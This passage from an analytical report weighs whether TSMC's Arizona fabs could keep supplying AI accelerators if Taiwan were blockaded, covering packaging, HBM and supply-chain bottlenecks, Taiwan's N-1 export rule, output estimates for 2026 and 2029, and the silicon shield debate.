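The blockade in Bloomberg's scenario would cost the United States about $1 trillion. A generous estimate of C, the yearly cost of the insurance, is the roughly $3.5 billion that all of TSMC's overseas fabs are costing it in 2026. If US fabs prevented 5% of the loss, the insurance would pay for itself if the yearly probability of a blockade were above 7%. If they prevented 20%, that threshold would fall below 2%. Bloomberg considers a total blockade unlikely, so the case for this insurance depends heavily on how much US fabs could still produce during one.

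Chip inventories would delay the effects of a cut-off. Bloomberg expects them to run out within weeks, while the 2022 McKinsey report found that many of the largest US technology companies could operate for several months. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that companies can't easily stockpile chips or switch suppliers, because a new chip may require software changes and new certification. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so a cut-off would mainly stop AI companies from adding computing power, which has been growing several-fold each year.

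### Whether US fabs could keep running

A US fab needs supplies and expertise from several Asian countries. The table gives estimates of which of these the fab could replace within a year. The estimates for photomasks, chemicals and spare parts are based on how fabs generally work, because no inventory figures from Phoenix were available.

| Input | Stock or substitute | Replaceable within a year? |
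|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | lines outside Taiwan, Intel's EMIB | a small part |
| HBM | South Korean plants | mostly in a blockade, much less in a war |
| Photomasks | masks already at the fab, other mask makers | yes for current chips, slowly for new ones |
| Chemicals and gases | safety stock, suppliers in other regions | mostly |
| Spare parts | toolmakers' depots, idle machines | mostly |
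| Visiting engineers | TSMC's Arizona staff, toolmakers' engineers | enough for a mature fab, perhaps not a new one |
| Process research | Intel's research in Oregon | no |

A lack of packaging would stop AI production first. If Taiwan were cut off today, unpackaged Blackwell wafers would pile up in Phoenix. Amkor has advanced packaging lines in South Korea, but Nvidia would have to qualify its product on them and find interposers. Using Intel's New Mexico plant would require a redesigned package. Either route would probably take many months. Substrates are easier to replace. According to Bloomberg, Japanese or South Korean suppliers could fill the gap if Intel lost its Taiwanese substrates, though shipping problems might limit them.

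Memory depends on Taiwan too. TSMC makes some of the base dies for HBM, so memory makers that buy them would need another foundry and a new design. Micron also has large memory fabs in Taiwan. Bloomberg assumes that a war would also disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan, which would make the shortage worse.

**Photomasks** are less urgent because one set can print thousands of wafers. A fab could keep making its current products with the masks it has, as long as it could clean and repair them. New designs would be harder to produce because TSMC makes most of its advanced masks itself, mainly in Taiwan, and few other companies can make masks for EUV scanners.

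**Chemical and gas supplies** were partly tested in 2026, when the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz. TSMC said in April that it bought helium, hydrogen and other materials from several regions and held safety stock. It expected higher prices but no near-term effect on operations, and its sales kept growing. But Japan makes most of the light-sensitive resist for EUV, and resist spoils within months, so a war that stopped Japanese exports would be much harder to manage than a blockade of Taiwan alone.

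Spare parts come from toolmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan, with some components from Taiwan. If these ran short, a fab could take parts from machines waiting to be installed, which would keep existing lines running but delay new ones.

In the strongest warning, Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in November that Arizona's fabs would shut down without Taiwan's help because the **engineers** who know how to build and run them live in Taiwan, according to 聯合新聞網. That is probably too pessimistic for the first fab, which has been in volume production for two years and has a large local staff. It is more convincing for a fab that is still ramping up production, when yields are low and experienced engineers matter most. Remote help might not be available either, since Bloomberg expects an invading China to launch cyberattacks or cut undersea cables.

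Losing TSMC's process research in Taiwan would hardly affect US output in the first year, but over several years TSMC's US fabs would fall behind. Intel is better protected because it develops 18A and 14A in Oregon. Its wafers could keep PCs and servers in production, although some of its processors also contain dies from TSMC. Intel couldn't quickly start making Nvidia's accelerators, because Nvidia would first have to redesign them for 18A.

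An energy disruption could stop Taiwan's chip supply even without an attack on a fab. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned in July that a break in Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

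US fabs would be easiest to keep running after an earthquake. Ships and planes could still bring memory from South Korea, and TSMC could send engineers and surviving equipment to Arizona. Taiwan's fabs could also recover within weeks or months. In a blockade, Taiwan's fabs might be undamaged but would lack imported materials. Bloomberg estimates the fabs could take months to resume exports after a blockade ended.

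### Taiwan's limits on exporting new processes

Taiwan's government also influences which processes reach Arizona. Under a rule known as N-1, TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is at least one generation behind its newest process at home. In November, Taipei Times (2024) described this as the law. Two months later the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, dismissed the limits as "old rules" and said companies should make their own decisions, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*.

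The government then reversed course. It backed a law to enforce N-1 with penalties, and Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the law would apply to TSMC's US production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. In *Now official*, heise expected the law to have little practical effect because TSMC already starts each new process in Taiwan.

A stricter rule, N-2, would require a gap of two generations. Taiwan News describes it as the current rule, while Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* says the government was only considering it. In February 2026 Mickle still called the requirement to put new technology in Taiwan first "unofficial". The effect of N-2 would depend on whether officials count A16 as a separate generation or part of the N2 family.

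| Arizona fab and planned start | N-1 | N-2, if A16 is a separate generation | N-2, if A16 is part of N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: N3, third quarter of 2027 | allowed | allowed once A16 is in production | not allowed |
| Third: N2, second half of 2028 | allowed once A14 or a separate A16 is in production | allowed once A14 is in production | not allowed |

The strictest reading of Taiwan's rule would block the second Arizona fab, the most important US source of accelerator dies before 2030. Taiwan is unlikely to apply the rule that way, because it has just signed an agreement that rewards TSMC for building in the United States. A one-generation lag (N-1) fits TSMC's existing plans and would do little to reduce the value of US output as a backup, because buyers would accept accelerators one generation old if Taiwan's supply stopped.

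### The insurance at the end of 2026 and of 2029

The table compares how much Arizona could contribute if Taiwan's supply stopped at the end of each year. The 2029 column uses the central case, and both columns assume 13 accelerators per wafer.

| | December 2026 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's logic capacity | 20,000 wafers a month, all N4 | 67,000, on N4, N3 and N2 |
| Accelerator dies in a year, at AI's normal share | enough for 0.5 million | enough for 3 million |
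| Accelerator dies in a year, if AI got every wafer | enough for 3 million | enough for 10 million |
| US packaging | Intel's EMIB | EMIB, plus TSMC's and Amkor's new plants if they open on time |
| Complete US production of HBM | none | none |

TSMC could move more wafers to AI in a crisis because it already makes accelerators on N4 and N3. The US government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of others. Phone and server makers would lose wafers, and Apple would be among the hardest hit.

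But the extra dies would be useful only if someone could package them. At the end of 2026, the United States could turn very few Phoenix dies into finished accelerators. If Taiwan's supply stopped at the end of 2029, TSMC's packaging plant could finish roughly 1.1 to 2.4 million over the following year, assuming it had opened in January 2029 and was building up to 20,000 wafers a month. Intel's New Mexico plant could finish up to 2.5 million more, but many of the dies designed for it would normally come from Taiwan. A reasonable range for the two plants together is 1 to 5 million accelerators, or 3–13% of normal world output in 2029.

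Even that range assumes enough HBM, which US memory plants couldn't supply without Asian plants. Stockpiling HBM in the United States would help, but at today's prices few companies would store enough for even a million accelerators.

US output should therefore offer much better protection against a loss of Taiwan's supply in 2029 than in 2026, mainly because of packaging. AI companies would still go without most of the new chips they had expected. An extra packaging line or a stockpile of memory would improve that protection more before 2030 than another fab would.

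### Whether US fabs make Taiwan less safe

Taiwan's importance in chipmaking may help protect it, an idea known as the silicon shield. The United States has a strong reason to defend the island's fabs, and China would damage its own economy by stopping them. If US fabs made Taiwan less necessary, that protection might weaken.

Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025) argues that this is already a danger because the United States is acquiring Taiwan's skilled workers and know-how as well as its fabs. Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025) covered similar concerns after TSMC expanded its Arizona plans. In a Project Syndicate article, former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu had already urged TSMC to balance diversification with deterrence (Hsu, 2022).

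Others think closer ties strengthen the shield. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that the United States has more reason to prevent a disruption when its production lines depend on Taiwanese companies. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* also predicts that joint work on AI chips will reinforce the shield. Freymann takes a middle position: he thinks Taiwan will help the United States diversify, but never so much that Americans no longer need the island.

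Gallagher sees dependence itself as a danger. He argues that AI has made Taiwan a more tempting target because whoever controls the island could cripple the US industry. He wants faster arms sales to Taiwan and more production in Arizona and Japan. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the same dependence could trap the United States.

The disagreement is partly about whether economic damage deters China at all. In 2021 US chip executives doubted that Xi Jinping would attack Taiwan, because China would suffer too. Mickle reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Sullivan told them autocrats would accept such losses. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost China 11% of its GDP in the first year. US fabs would barely reduce that loss, so they do little to weaken this part of the deterrent.

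US fabs could weaken America's reason to defend Taiwan, but probably not before 2030. Until then, the United States could finish only a few million accelerators a year without Taiwan, so it would still have a great deal to lose. The risk is greater in the 2030s, especially if Lutnick gets the 50-50 split he wants and the United States also builds the packaging, memory and research it now lacks. Leaders in Washington and Beijing might start acting on the expectation that America will need Taiwan less before the fabs are finished.
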